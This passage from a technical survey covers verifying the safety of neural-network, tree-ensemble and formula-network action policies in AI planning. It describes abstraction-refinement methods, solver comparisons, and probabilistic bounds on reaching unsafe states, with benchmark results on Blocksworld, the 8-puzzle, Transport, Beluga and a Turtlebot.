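|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 11.5 hours |
| only the split by operator | 17 | 113 s |
| only shared slack variables | 8 | 11.7 hours |
| only failed applicability tests | 8 | 95 s |
| only variable bounds | 14 | 44 s |
| all except the split by operator | 14 | 41 s |
| all except shared slack variables | 18 | 41 s |
| all except failed applicability tests | 18 | 44 s |
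| all except variable bounds | 18 | 87 s |
| all four | 18 | 40 s |

The four improvements together made verification about 1,000 times as fast for the four-block policy, the largest gain among the instances that the baseline could decide. For the Transport policies, which the baseline already decided in less than a minute, verification became 25 to 48 times as fast.

Splitting by operator mattered most. Without it, the tool decided none of the policies for six or eight blocks, even with the other three improvements. On the smaller problems and the 8-puzzle, simplifying with variable bounds could largely replace the split. Shared slack variables made little difference. No configuration was fastest on every instance, but using all four improvements gave the lowest total time.

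Vinzent's public repository for these experiments, *PPAToolset*, has a separate switch for each improvement, so others can repeat the comparison. The code runs on a modified version of Marabou because two of the improvements change how the solver handles disjunctions.

### Instances lost and gained

With all four improvements, the tool decided 18 instances, compared with 19 for the same method without the filter and the reach-avoid property. It lost four Blocksworld instances and gained three from the 8-puzzle. The table gives a selection:

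| Problem | Neurons per layer | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, no counters | 16 | safe, 5 s | safe, 17 s |
| 6 blocks, no counters | 16 | safe, 98 s | safe, 6.3 h |
| 6 blocks, no counters | 32 | safe, 68 s | safe, 2.1 h |
| 6 blocks, no counters | 64 | safe, 10 min | undecided |
| 8 blocks, no counters | 16 | safe, 2.2 h | undecided |
| 8 blocks, counters | 16 | unsafe, 82 s | unsafe, 11 min |
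| 8-puzzle, no counters | 32 | safe, 4.4 h | unsafe, 3.4 h |
| 8-puzzle, no counters | 64 | undecided | unsafe, 3.1 h |
| 8-puzzle, counters | 32 | undecided | unsafe, 2.8 h |
| 8-puzzle, counters | 64 | undecided | unsafe, 8.0 h |

The filtered version decided about as many instances as the unfiltered one, but for six blocks without counters, the filter made verification take 112 times as long with 32 neurons per layer and 232 times as long with 16. Vinzent and Hoffmann describe the two versions as close in performance, which is not true of these times.

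The gains come from easier verification problems rather than a faster method. With the filter, all six 8-puzzle policies are unsafe, and the loop can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe run, whereas proving safety requires covering every reachable abstract state. Vinzent and Hoffmann presume that, without the filter, the three policies decided only with it had also been avoiding unsafe states by stalling. The 2023 proof confirms this for the network without counters, but it remains unconfirmed for the two with counters.

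In Blocksworld, eight policies were safe both with and without the filter, so their safety does not depend on stalling. The four lost instances were all safe without the filter, but it is unknown whether they stay safe with it.

The unsafe verdicts are for networks trained without the filter, which Vinzent and Hoffmann applied afterward so that they could compare verification times directly. A network trained with the filter might choose better in the states where these policies stalled.

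The reach-avoid property changed no verdict and added little to the running time. This is unsurprising for two of the three problem families. Jain and colleagues report that the Transport policies never reach the goal either, so ending runs at the goal does not affect them. The new definition could make a difference only for the Blocksworld policies, and those that are safe up to the goal are also safe beyond it.

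The filter remained computationally demanding in later work. When Vinzent and colleagues extended the method to probabilities in 2026, they completed the analysis for 12 of 19 instances without the filter but only 4 of 13 with it.

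## Tree ensembles and real-valued states, 2024 to 2026

Work up to 2024 made the verifier faster or more general, but the policy was still a neural network. Jain and colleagues instead used tree ensembles, a common alternative to neural networks, as the policy. The forward search uses the policy only in the transition test, so they needed only a different solver for that test. They chose Veritas, a solver for tree ensembles.

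Training trees for verification was an older idea. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) described how to turn a neural policy into a decision tree and used an SMT solver to prove such a tree correct for the first ten steps of a pole-balancing task, whereas the forward search covers runs of any length.

### Policies made of decision trees

A decision tree is a series of tests, such as x < 3, that each compare one state variable with a constant. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which contains a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from several trees. The policy has one ensemble per action label and picks the label with the highest sum.

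Two trees with six leaves each can replace the toy network. One outputs x, the other outputs −y, and their sum is the output for dec. The output for wait is a single leaf with the value 0.5. This ensemble picks dec exactly when x ≥ y + 1, as the network does.

Every leaf corresponds to a box, a region in which each variable lies between two constants. Inside a box that touches only one leaf of each tree, all outputs are constant, so the policy always picks the same label. A ReLU network has no such boxes, because its outputs change with every variable and its decision boundaries can be slanted. Verifying an ensemble is still NP-complete, since the number of possible leaf combinations multiplies with each added tree.

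### How Veritas searches

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, presented Veritas, which treats verification as an optimisation problem. To find out whether the policy picks label l anywhere in a box, Veritas looks for the input with the largest value of

output(l) − highest output of any other label

The search splits the original box into smaller ones until it reaches one that touches only one leaf of each tree. If the value there is positive, the policy picks l throughout that smaller box. If the largest value in the original box is not positive, no input in that box makes l the unique top choice.

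Suppose we want to know whether the toy policy picks dec anywhere with x ≤ 2 and y ≥ 2. The first tree outputs at most 2 and the second at most −2, so dec scores at most 0. That is too low for the policy to pick it over wait, so the search can rule out dec without cutting the box. If the condition is y ≥ 1 instead, the bound for dec is 1, which is too high to rule it out. The search then cuts the box down to x = 2 and y = 1, where dec has the highest score by 0.5.

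If Veritas cannot find the exact maximum, it can still return bounds on that value. These bounds are often enough for a transition test, which depends only on the sign of the maximum.

A policy usually has more than two labels, and many earlier tools compared them two at a time. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, showed that this can give wrong results, because a label may outscore each of the others in some state without outscoring all of them in the same state. Their extension of Veritas compares all labels at once.

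### Constraints as penalty trees

Veritas accepts only box constraints, which place a variable between two constants. A transition test also needs constraints such as x ≥ y and x′ = x − 1. Jain and colleagues turn each of these into extra trees that lower the output of the tested label wherever the constraint fails.

Their example is the constraint y − x = 3. If x and y are integers from 0 to 5, only (0, 3), (1, 4) and (2, 5) satisfy it. The other 33 pairs violate it, and each gets its own tree. The tree for x = 1 and y = 3 tests whether 1 ≤ x < 2 and 3 ≤ y < 4, and outputs a penalty δ if so and 0 otherwise.

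The penalty has to be large enough that the label cannot win. For each label, add up the largest leaf of every tree, and let ν_max be the highest of these sums. Let ν_min be the lowest sum of smallest leaves. The penalty is

δ = ν_min − ν_max

No label's output exceeds ν_max or falls below ν_min. In a state that violates the constraint, the tested label l and any other label k therefore satisfy

output(l) + δ ≤ ν_max + δ = ν_min ≤ output(k)

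In the toy policy, the output for dec lies between −5 and 5, so δ = −10. Even at (5, 0), where dec has its highest output, the penalty reduces it to −5, below the 0.5 for wait. States that satisfy the constraint get no penalty, so the policy's choice there doesn't change. For several constraints, the encoding adds the trees for all of them, and one violation is enough to prevent the policy from choosing the label.

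In the worst case, δ only makes the label tie with competing labels. That is enough for a test that requires a strict win, but such a test misses ties, as the network encoding did. Ties matter more for trees because their outputs are constant within a box, so a tie can cover the whole box. A test that accepts tied labels would need a slightly larger penalty.

The test takes the next state as extra inputs, which the policy's own trees ignore. In the toy system, testing a dec transition from x ≥ y to x < y adds 97 penalty trees to the policy's three: 15 for the source, 31 for x′ = x − 1, 30 for y′ = y and 21 for the target. The number of penalty trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a constraint, so the method depends on constraints with few variables, which Jain and colleagues consider typical for these problems.

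### Disjunctions through auxiliary variables

Jain and colleagues need only one query for a test that contains disjunctions such as "A or B", with an auxiliary variable for each alternative. Running a separate query for each combination of alternatives would require 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries for ten disjunctions with three alternatives each.

The disjunction "y − x = 3 or x + y = 4", for example, uses auxiliary variables a and b. Setting a to 0 requires the first constraint to hold, and setting it to 1 removes that requirement. The variable b does the same for the second constraint. The penalty trees for each constraint now apply only if its variable is 0. One more tree outputs δ if both variables are 1, which penalizes requiring neither constraint.

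At (1, 3) the second constraint holds, so Veritas can avoid every penalty by setting a = 1 and b = 0. At (1, 1) both constraints fail, and all four settings of a and b lead to a penalty. The encoding grows with the number of alternatives instead of the number of their combinations.

The same trees handle applicability filtering by penalising each label, other than the tested one, wherever it is not applicable. If all the other labels are penalised, the tested label could be selected despite violating a constraint of its own. To prevent this, Jain and colleagues add a dummy label whose output is always ν_min, which a penalised label cannot exceed.

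### Real-valued variables

A real-valued variable has infinitely many values, so a tool cannot list the ones that violate a constraint. Jain and colleagues instead divide the state space into boxes, using the constants in the policy's tests. Suppose the constraint is y − x = 1, and the trees compare x only with 1.3 and y only with 2.4, which gives four boxes. An SMT solver checks each box to see whether the constraint can hold there, and the encoding penalises the boxes where it cannot. The only such box here is x < 1.3 and y ≥ 2.4, where y − x is always greater than 1.1.

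The point (0, 0) violates the constraint but gets no penalty. This does not affect a yes-or-no answer, because (1, 2) lies in the same box, satisfies the constraint and gets the same label. But the input that Veritas returns may violate the constraint, so it cannot be used directly as a witness.

Jain and colleagues state that the encoding stays exact for several constraints if each gets its own trees. This is not true in general, because two constraints can each have a solution in a box without sharing one. If the second constraint is y − x = 0.5, the point (1, 1.5) satisfies it and lies in the same box as (1, 2), so the box gets no penalty even though no point satisfies both constraints. The error can only add solutions, so, as with continuous relaxation, the graph may contain extra transitions but a safety proof remains valid.

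Each forward search still ends when the state space is infinite, because the number of abstract states is finite, but the refinement loop may run forever. For example, let x be a real number between 0 and 2 that starts at 0, with one operator that doubles x if x ≤ 1. The unsafe condition is x ≥ 1, and the system is safe because x stays at 0. The 2023 refinement step first adds the predicate x ≥ 1, then its weakest precondition x ≥ 1/2, then x ≥ 1/4, and so on. A spurious path always remains, because some positive number below the last threshold reaches 1 by repeated doubling. The predicate x ≤ 0 would complete the proof at once, but the loop never adds it. If x were a whole number, x ≥ 1 would be enough to prove safety.

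Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, likewise guarantee an answer only for finite state spaces.

### Training the trees

Jain and colleagues trained the trees to imitate neural policies. They ran each policy from 5,000 random start states, recorded its outputs, and fitted ensembles of 5 to 30 trees to them. Some ensembles were gradient-boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and others were random forests, where the trees are trained independently. Jain and colleagues then tested the ensembles in 10,000 simulated runs, discarded any that had an unsafe run, and kept the one with the highest reward among the rest.

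For Blocksworld, Jain and colleagues trained the trees to imitate the earlier neural policies. The earlier Transport policies had never reached the goal, and further training with rewards did not help, so they wrote a policy by hand, trained a network to imitate it, and trained the trees to imitate that network. They also made a version of Transport with an extra variable that counts the packages to the left of the truck, which made safe policies easier to train.

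Beluga, a new benchmark, is a simplified logistics problem from Airbus. Parts arrive on a Beluga transport plane, and the factory may need them in a different order, so some have to wait in racks. Which part the factory requests next is non-deterministic. A state is unsafe if every rack is full, which reflects a practical rule to keep one rack free.

In almost all cases, the trees picked the same action as their teacher in nearly every state and reached the goal equally often. The exception was Beluga, where good tree policies were sometimes hard to train.

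### Verification times

Veritas was at least ten times as fast as Z3 and Gurobi in the same forward search, except on the smallest Blocksworld problems, where Gurobi was comparably fast. The tree policies were faster to verify than their neural teachers in every case but one, often by orders of magnitude.

Schubert and Höller, in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, later reran the forward search with Veritas on the same tree policies. The table sets their times beside the 2023 times for the teachers. The limits were 12 hours and 4 gigabytes in both experiments, but the runs come from different studies, so only large differences mean much:

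| Problem | Neurons per layer in teacher | Neural teacher | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, no counters | 16 | 8.6 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| 4 blocks, counters | 64 | 7.0 h | 7 s | 4 s |
| 6 blocks, no counters | 64 | 1.6 h | 58 s | 19 s |
| 8 blocks, no counters | 64 | undecided | 3.4 h | undecided |

The six Beluga policies each took between 5 and 26 seconds to verify. Only one tree policy, a boosted ensemble for Transport, was slower to verify than its teacher, and it took 18 minutes in the rerun. This policy passed the 10,000 simulated runs but is unsafe, and Schubert and Höller's own method found the fault in its first iteration.

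Their method stores exact sets of states instead of using predicates. It represents these sets as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that save space by merging identical parts, and computes the successors of a whole set at once. Its best version decided 27 of the 30 policies, compared with 26 for the forward search, and was much faster on some large problems. For six blocks with counters, it verified the random forest in 12 seconds, while the forward search took 35 minutes. The method requires every variable to have finitely many values.

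The model checker nuXmv also did far better on trees than on networks, although its explicit predicate abstraction still ran out of memory on every problem. Without applicability filtering, nuXmv's best algorithms were about as fast as the forward search on Beluga and on Transport with the extra variable, and with filtering some were faster. The forward search still did better in Blocksworld and mostly in the original Transport.

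### The Turtlebot

The Turtlebot is a small robot that measures distances with a laser sensor and can move forward or rotate left or right. Earlier work trained neural policies for it and checked whether they ever drive it into a wall directly ahead. Jain and colleagues instead start the robot K steps from the nearest obstacle and check whether it ever hits an obstacle.

The sensor readings change non-linearly, which the model's linear updates cannot express. The model therefore allows each reading to take any value in an interval that contains the true one. A proof that the model is safe also holds for the robot's original environment, but an unsafe run found in the model may not exist in that environment.

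Verification took about the same time for every value of K when the teacher never drove into a wall directly ahead. Jain and colleagues explain that the search found the same simple reason for safety at any distance. When the teacher did drive into such a wall, verification time grew with K for the network and the boosted trees but stayed short for the random forest. Both kinds of trees were safe because they rotate the robot at the last step, where their teacher drives into the wall, but this was luck, since nothing in their training had encouraged it. Every nuXmv algorithm ran out of time or memory on the Turtlebot.

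These were the first results of the method for an infinite state space. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) verifies trees with real-valued states differently. It cuts the set of start states into boxes along the tree's tests, moves each box one step forward, and repeats. This also works for non-linear systems, but only for a limited number of steps. On the pole-balancing task, VESPA proved an average of 64 safe steps for the original policies. König and colleagues then trained the policies further, starting many runs from states that had led to failures, and the average rose to at least 92 steps. They still proved no policy safe for the full 200 steps, mostly because the growing number of boxes used up the memory.

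### Formula neural networks

In 2026, Putrich and colleagues tried another replacement for ordinary networks, the formula neural network. Its first layer turns the state into true-or-false features. Each neuron in the next layer joins some of these features with either "and" or "or", so one neuron might compute "x ≥ 3 and y ≤ 2". The output layer scores each action by adding up the weights of the formulas that are true. A general-purpose solver can handle such neurons, so the team used one, Z3, for the transition tests.

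They trained the networks to imitate neural teachers on 26 benchmarks. Some learned only which action the teacher picks, and others learned the teacher's score for every action. The table shows the results for networks whose features come from the guards and from the goal and unsafe conditions. Each verification run had 24 hours and 16 gigabytes:

| Policy | Runs that reach the goal | Runs that fail | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
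|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teachers | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Formula networks trained on actions | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Formula networks trained on scores | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Networks trained on actions performed about as well as their teachers, but only one was proved safe. More of the networks trained on scores were proved safe, probably because scores also indicate how bad an unsafe action is. However, these networks often could not reproduce the scores accurately. On one problem, which involved a truck on icy roads, even the best of them reached the goal 70 percentage points less often than its teacher.

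Verification was often at least ten times as fast as for the teachers, and in the most extreme case it took 43 seconds instead of 6.3 hours. Using one feature for every possible value of every variable made the formulas about eight times as long and left 19 to 21 policies undecided.

The comparison somewhat favours the formula networks, because each of their results in the table is the best of six networks, chosen first by verification outcome, while each benchmark had only one teacher. The new representation did not necessarily cause the many unsafe verdicts, since 18 of the 21 undecided teachers also had unsafe runs that sampling could find.

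### A different policy or a faster verifier

Jain and colleagues suggest that trees often offer a better trade-off between quality and verifiability than networks, at least where full verification is realistic. The nuXmv results are good evidence for this, because this general-purpose program could not prove any neural policy safe but became competitive when the policies were trees. The gain therefore does not come only from Veritas. The solver also matters, since Veritas was at least ten times as fast as its rivals on the same trees.

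Part of the gain may come from the ensembles' smaller size. For four blocks with counters, each ensemble had five trees, while the teacher had 128 ReLU neurons. A smaller network can also be quick to verify; the smallest four-block policy took 8.6 seconds. For eight blocks without counters, the boosted trees took 3.4 hours, whereas Vinzent and Hoffmann needed 2.2 hours for a network with 16 neurons per layer. None of these studies compared trees with the smallest network that performs equally well.

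A safety proof for a tree policy does not apply to the teacher policy it was trained to imitate, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the trees. Good performance does not prove that a policy is safe. König and colleagues tested a tree with an almost perfect score at pole balancing and found 12 unsafe runs when they started it from 100 million random states.

Trees also make it easier to repair a policy after verification fails, because a state reaches only one leaf in each tree, while any weight in a network might affect the decision. Cascioli and colleagues can therefore correct a bad decision by changing a few leaf values as little as possible. On almost all of their 13 problem domains, repeated repairs made the policy safe from more start states without making it reach the goal less often. Verification of the repaired policies often ran out of time, but it proved some of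 them safe.

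## Bounds on the probability of an unsafe state, 2025 to 2026

Up to 2024, the method could only classify a policy as safe or unsafe. The model assigned no probabilities to outcomes, so one possible run to an unsafe state made the policy unsafe. A policy that failed once in a million runs therefore got the same result as one that always failed. If every action carried a small risk, as it would in Racetrack if accelerations could fail, no policy could be classified as safe.

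Vinzent and colleagues had trained their Blocksworld and 8-puzzle policies in simulations where moves failed with known probabilities, but had left those probabilities out of verification. They added the probabilities to verification in a 2025 workshop paper, with a revised version in 2026. The new method takes a trained policy and covers runs of any length, whereas other work on neural policies with probabilistic outcomes had covered a limited number of steps or trained the policy together with a certificate of its safety.

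### A bound instead of a verdict

An operator still has a label and a guard, but it now has several possible updates, with probabilities that add up to 1. Several operators may still share a label, and the model has no probabilities for choosing among them. An adversary is a rule that chooses one of these operators for each state. Once the policy and the adversary are fixed, the only uncertainty left is which update occurs, so each start state has a definite probability of leading to an unsafe state.

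The user supplies a bound p between 0 and 1. Vinzent and colleagues call a policy unsafe if, for some adversary and start state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state exceeds p. With p = 0, this is the earlier question of whether the policy can reach an unsafe state at all.

Suppose the toy system's dec action sometimes slips. It lowers x by 1 with probability 0.9 and by 2 with probability 0.1, and its guard is now x ≥ 2 so that x cannot become negative. The start condition is x = 5 and the unsafe condition is x ≤ y − 1, as before. From (5, 4), the network picks dec once. With probability 0.1 the system slips to (3, 4), which is unsafe, and otherwise it waits forever at (4, 4). The other start states have these probabilities:

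| Start value of y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an unsafe state | 0 | 0.0909 | 0.091 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0 |

The worst start state determines the result, so the policy is safe for a probability bound of p = 0.1 and unsafe for any smaller bound. The older method would only classify the policy as unsafe.

### From one successor to several

An abstract transition now leads from one abstract state to a distribution, which assigns an abstract state to each possible update. Wachter, Zhang and Hermanns, in *Probabilistic Model Checking Modulo Theories*, had introduced such transitions in 2007 for systems without a neural network. For an operator with k updates, the transition test looks for a single state s that meets these conditions:

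- s belongs to the source abstract state and satisfies the guard
- the first update turns s into a state in the first target, the second update turns s into a state in the second target, and so on up to the k-th
- the policy picks the operator's label in s

All targets have to come from the same s. In the toy system, let the predicates be x ≥ y and x ≥ y + 1, which give the abstract states x ≥ y + 1, x = y and x < y. Three of the nine pairs of targets for dec from x ≥ y + 1 pass the test:

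| After lowering x by 1 (0.9) | After lowering x by 2 (0.1) | Witness (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ y + 1 | x ≥ y + 1 | (5, 2) |
| x ≥ y + 1 | x = y | (5, 3) |
| x = y | x < y | (5, 4) |

At x = y the network never picks dec, so an abstract run has at most one 0.1 chance of becoming unsafe. The abstract graph therefore gives a maximum probability of 0.1, which is exact. If the tool tested each target separately, it would also accept the pair "x ≥ y + 1 and x < y", because each target occurs for some state. An abstract run could then take that transition repeatedly, with a 0.1 risk each time, and the maximum would rise to 1.

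The graph still contains all behaviour of the real system, so its maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state is an upper bound on the real maximum, though the bound can be loose. For example, if x ≥ y is the only predicate, the abstract state x ≥ y contains both (5, 4) and states where the ordinary step is harmless. The abstract run can therefore take the risky step forever, and the maximum is again 1.

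With n predicates, an operator with k updates has up to 2ᵏⁿ combinations of targets. But when Vinzent and colleagues built the reachable graph for predicate lists of increasing length, the probabilistic version took only slightly longer than the old one, which uses a separate transition for each outcome. They attribute this to the small number of outcomes per operator. The network also appears only once in each test, because the policy chooses before chance determines the outcome.

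The tool finds the maximum with FRET-LRTDP, an algorithm from probabilistic planning that expands only the part of the graph needed to identify the worst adversary and start state. The standard method, value iteration, requires the whole reachable graph.

Wachter and colleagues had already obtained useful bounds for systems without a neural network. They used their tool, PASS, to analyse a version of the Philips protocol that Graf and Saidi had verified in 1997, in which each message is now lost with some probability. If the sender may repeat a message at least twice, the probability that the receiver gets no part of the file is at most 8 in a million, for files of any length. The probability that the sender does not report success grows with the length of the file, and the same approach gave only the useless bound of 1 until they fixed the length. PASS took most of its predicates from the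 program and the property, but the user had to add some by hand.

### A counterexample made of many paths

With probabilities, a counterexample consists of an adversary and an abstract start state for which the total probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds the bound p. One abstract path to an unsafe state is enough in the non-probabilistic case, but here a single path may be far too unlikely to exceed p. The adversary and start state may allow infinitely many such paths, because an abstract run can go round a loop any number of times before it becomes unsafe.

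Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, proved that finitely many of these paths are always enough, because if infinitely many probabilities add up to more than p, the running total passes p after finitely many terms. To keep the set small, their algorithm takes the most probable paths first. If each step has length −log(probability), the most probable path is the shortest one, so standard shortest-path algorithms can find it.

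For the slipping toy system with x ≥ y as the only predicate, the paths have probabilities 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and the first n add up to 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Exceeding a bound of 0.15 takes 2 paths, a bound of 0.5 takes 7, and a bound of 0.95 takes 29. Other systems need far more paths. In a protocol for electing a leader among several computers, Han and colleagues found that the number of paths can grow double exponentially with the protocol's parameters.

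A counterexample may be spurious even if each path in the set is possible. Suppose a system has two variables, y and c. The value of y is between 0 and 5, can be anything in that range at the start, and never changes, while c starts at 0. The policy first picks "draw", which sets c to 1 with probability 0.1, to 2 with probability 0.1, and to 3 otherwise. It then picks "push", which leads to an unsafe state. If c = 1, push is applicable only when y ≤ 2, and if c = 2, only when y ≥ 3. If c = 3, push is never applicable.

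If the predicates distinguish the values of c but not those of y, the abstract graph has two unsafe paths, one through c = 1 and one through c = 2. Each has probability 0.1, so their total of 0.2 exceeds a bound of 0.15. However, the first path is possible only from start states with y ≤ 2, and the second only from those with y ≥ 3. The probability of reaching an unsafe state from any real start state is therefore only 0.1, and the policy is safe for this bound.

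Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang identified this problem in *Probabilistic CEGAR* (2008), which added a refinement loop to PASS. With the loop, PASS used far fewer states than the probabilistic model checker PRISM when much of a system's detail was irrelevant. In a wireless network protocol, raising one limit from 5 to 6 increased PRISM's model from 5.2 to 12.6 million states, while the abstraction stayed at 34,000. PASS finished the largest version in 311 seconds, while PRISM ran out of time after two hours. PASS was slower on one property of the Philips protocol, where almost every detail mattered, taking 91 seconds to PRISM's 26.

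### Four reasons for a spurious counterexample

The 2026 method combines the checks of Hermanns and colleagues with those for neural policies, which gives four ways for a counterexample to fail. The table changes the example with draw and push to produce each of them:

| Reason | Change to the example | Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| The system lacks one of the paths | runs start only with y ≤ 2, so push is never applicable with c = 2 | the failed constraint and its weakest preconditions |
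| The policy leaves one of the paths | runs start only with y ≤ 2, and push is applicable for every y, but with c = 2 the policy picks it only if y ≥ 3 | witness splitting, as in 2023 |
| No start state allows enough of the paths | none | start witness splitting |
| No start state makes the policy follow enough of the paths | push is applicable for every y, but the policy picks it with c = 1 only if y ≤ 2 and with c = 2 only if y ≥ 3 | start witness splitting |

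The tool checks for them in an order that postpones queries about the network:

1. Compute the maximum probability in the abstract graph. If it is at most p, the policy is safe.
2. Otherwise, take the most probable path of the counterexample that is not yet in the set. Check whether the system could follow it from some start state, ignoring the policy. If not, refine and return to step 1. If so, add the path to the set, and repeat until the total exceeds p.
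3. Find the start state that allows the most probable selection of these paths, still ignoring the policy. If the selection's total is greater than p, go on to step 4. Otherwise, either collect more paths or split the start states and return to step 1.
4. Keep only the selected paths. Check for each one whether the policy follows it from some start state. If not, refine by witness splitting and return to step 1.
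5. Check whether the policy follows all the selected paths from one common start state. If so, the policy is unsafe. If not, split the start states and return to step 1.

### The best start state

Step 3 is a MaxSMT problem. An ordinary SMT solver has to satisfy every constraint, while a MaxSMT solver gets a weight for some constraints and looks for a solution that satisfies the greatest total weight. A path specifies the operator and the outcome of every step, so the start state determines the whole run. The path's weakest precondition describes the start states that can follow it, and its weight is its probability. If Cᵢ is this condition for path i and pᵢ is the path's probability, Z3 computes

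max over start states s of Σᵢ pᵢ · [Cᵢ holds in s]

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, the conditions are y ≤ 2 and y ≥ 3, each with weight 0.1. No value of y satisfies both, so the maximum is 0.1.

The set contains only some of the counterexample's paths, so a maximum of at most p does not by itself prove that the counterexample is spurious. Let U be the total probability of the paths outside the set. If the maximum plus U is at most p, no start state can exceed the bound, and the counterexample is spurious. This holds in the example, where the maximum is 0.1, U = 0 and p = 0.15. If U were 0.08, the sum would be 0.18, and the tool would have to add more paths before it could decide.

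Loops could make the tool collect paths forever, so it stops once the set's total probability exceeds p and the set contains a path with a probability below 0.00001. If the maximum is still not greater than p, the tool splits the start states without having settled the question.

Start witness splitting takes one start state for the selected paths and one for each path left out, but in step 5 it takes one for each selected path. For every variable v, it adds a predicate v ≤ k for each distinct value k in these states except the largest. For example, if the solver returns y = 1 for the path through c = 1 and y = 4 for the path through c = 2, the new predicate is y ≤ 1. The start states with y ≥ 2 still include some for both paths, so the loop needs another round. If the solver then returns y = 2 and y = 5, the new predicate is y ≤ 2. Every abstract start state now has a maximum probability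 of 0.1, which proves the policy safe for p = 0.15.

### What the theorems guarantee

Vinzent and colleagues prove that the analysis of each counterexample ends, that the whole loop ends, and that both of its verdicts are correct. The termination proof extends the 2023 proof to start witness splitting, which likewise separates at least two states that the old predicates grouped together.

The analysis can dismiss a real counterexample. Few solvers can handle a MaxSMT problem that contains a neural network, so step 3 ignores the policy when selecting paths, and step 5 considers only those paths. Suppose three paths lead to an unsafe state, each with probability 0.1, and the bound is 0.15. Ignoring the policy, the start state y = 1 allows paths 1 and 2, and y = 4 allows paths 2 and 3. The solver may select paths 1 and 2. If the policy follows only path 1 from y = 1 but follows paths 2 and 3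 from y = 4, step 5 finds no counterexample, although the policy is unsafe because it reaches an unsafe state from y = 4 with probability 0.2.

This mistake delays the verdict but cannot make it wrong, because the loop returns "safe" only if the maximum probability in the abstract graph, an upper bound on the real probability, is at most p. In the example, the failed check adds the predicate y ≤ 1, so the tool can now select paths 2 and 3 in the group with y ≥ 2 and find the real violation.

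### Narrowing the interval

A user without a particular bound in mind can have the tool find an interval for the worst-case probability. The interval starts as 0 to 1. Its upper end is the smallest maximum probability computed from any abstract graph so far. Its lower end is the largest total probability found for a set of paths that the policy actually follows from one start state. Both ends are valid throughout the run, so the interval is useful even if the run stops early.

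By default, the tool begins with p = 0 and changes p in steps of 0.05. If it proves the policy unsafe for the current p, it raises p and continues with the paths it has collected. If it proves the policy safe, it lowers p. If the counterexample is spurious, it refines the abstraction, keeping all the old predicates. The tool stops when the interval is at most 0.05 wide.

In the slipping toy system, the first abstraction gives a maximum probability of 1 of reaching an unsafe state. Its most probable path is real, since (5, 4) follows it with probability 0.1, so the interval becomes [0.1, 1]. Checking more paths doesn't raise the lower bound, because no start state reaches an unsafe state with probability above 0.1. The upper bound falls only when a refinement separates x = y from x ≥ y + 1. The predicate x ≤ y, the weakest precondition of the unsafe condition for the ordinary dec step, separates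 them and gives [0.1, 0.1].

Searching for the interval often took little longer than checking one given bound. For one four-block policy, the interval search settled p = 0.2 after 7,553 seconds, while a run for that bound alone took 7,130. For another, the interval search took 1,145 seconds and a direct check of p = 0.5 took 399. With applicability filtering, the direct check of p = 0.5 for this second policy ran out of time, but the interval search proved the bound in 2,056 seconds. The interval search probably succeeded because a small p needs few paths per counterexample, so the early rounds supply good predicates before the tool handles large sets of paths. Other step sizes, and starting from p = 1, gave similar running times overall.

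### Results on 32 instances

For the experiments, Vinzent and colleagues changed the benchmarks so that random events could lead to unsafe states. In Blocksworld, blocks sometimes drop onto the table, and a state with too many blocks on the table is unsafe. In the 8-puzzle, a tile may move to a forbidden position by chance. In Transport, a truck that has loaded more than one package may drop one. Each run had 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory.

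The tool reached an interval of at most 0.05 on 16 of 32 instances. The table gives a selection, with the times for counterexample analysis and the sizes of the path sets from the workshop version:

| Problem | Neurons per layer | Filter | Interval | Total time | Counterexample analysis | Largest path set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, no counters | 16 | no | [0.37, 0.41] | 18 s | 1 s | 75 |
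| 4 blocks, no counters | 64 | no | [0.17, 0.19] | 2.1 h | 1 s | 5 |
| 6 blocks, no counters | 32 | no | [0.27, 0.30] | 4.0 h | 1 s | 258 |
| 8 blocks, no counters | 32 | no | [0.95, 1] | 8.7 h | 1 s | 29 |
| 8-puzzle, no counters | 64 | yes | [0.95, 1] | 2.7 h | 2.7 h | 209,271 |
| 4 blocks, counters | 16 | yes | [0.34, 0.42] | unfinished | 12.0 h | 104,411 |
| 6 blocks, counters | 16 | no | [0.86, 1] | unfinished | 12.0 h | 420,997 |
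| Transport | 32 | yes | [0.1, 1] | unfinished | 2.6 h | 2 |
| 8-puzzle, counters | 32 | no | [0.1, 1] | unfinished | 33 s | 2 |

Ten of the 16 finished instances have a lower bound of at least 0.95, so the policy is almost certain to become unsafe from its worst start state. The ten include all four finished instances with applicability filtering. In six of the ten, the largest set contained exactly 29 paths, which is how many times a risk of 0.1 must be repeated for the cumulative probability to exceed 0.95. These policies probably keep moving blocks until too many have dropped.

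The other six finished instances have intervals between 0.17 and 0.41. No upper bound in the experiments was below 0.19, so none of the policies was shown to be safe enough for a system where failures matter. The intervals distinguish a risk of one in five from near certainty, which the older verdict could not. Simulation from a known start state would also reveal risks of this size quickly, so only the upper bound needs a proof.

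### Where the time went

Ten of the 16 unfinished instances, all four for Transport and six of the eight for the 8-puzzle, stayed at [0.1, 1]. Their upper bound never moved from 1, and the largest set of paths contained only two. The toy system has the same interval after its first real path, before any useful refinement. On nine of the ten, counterexample analysis took at most 4 per cent of the time, so most of the time went into building and searching the abstract graph. On the tenth, the Transport instance in the table, counterexample analysis took 21 per cent, almost all of it spent checking whether the policy follows a path.

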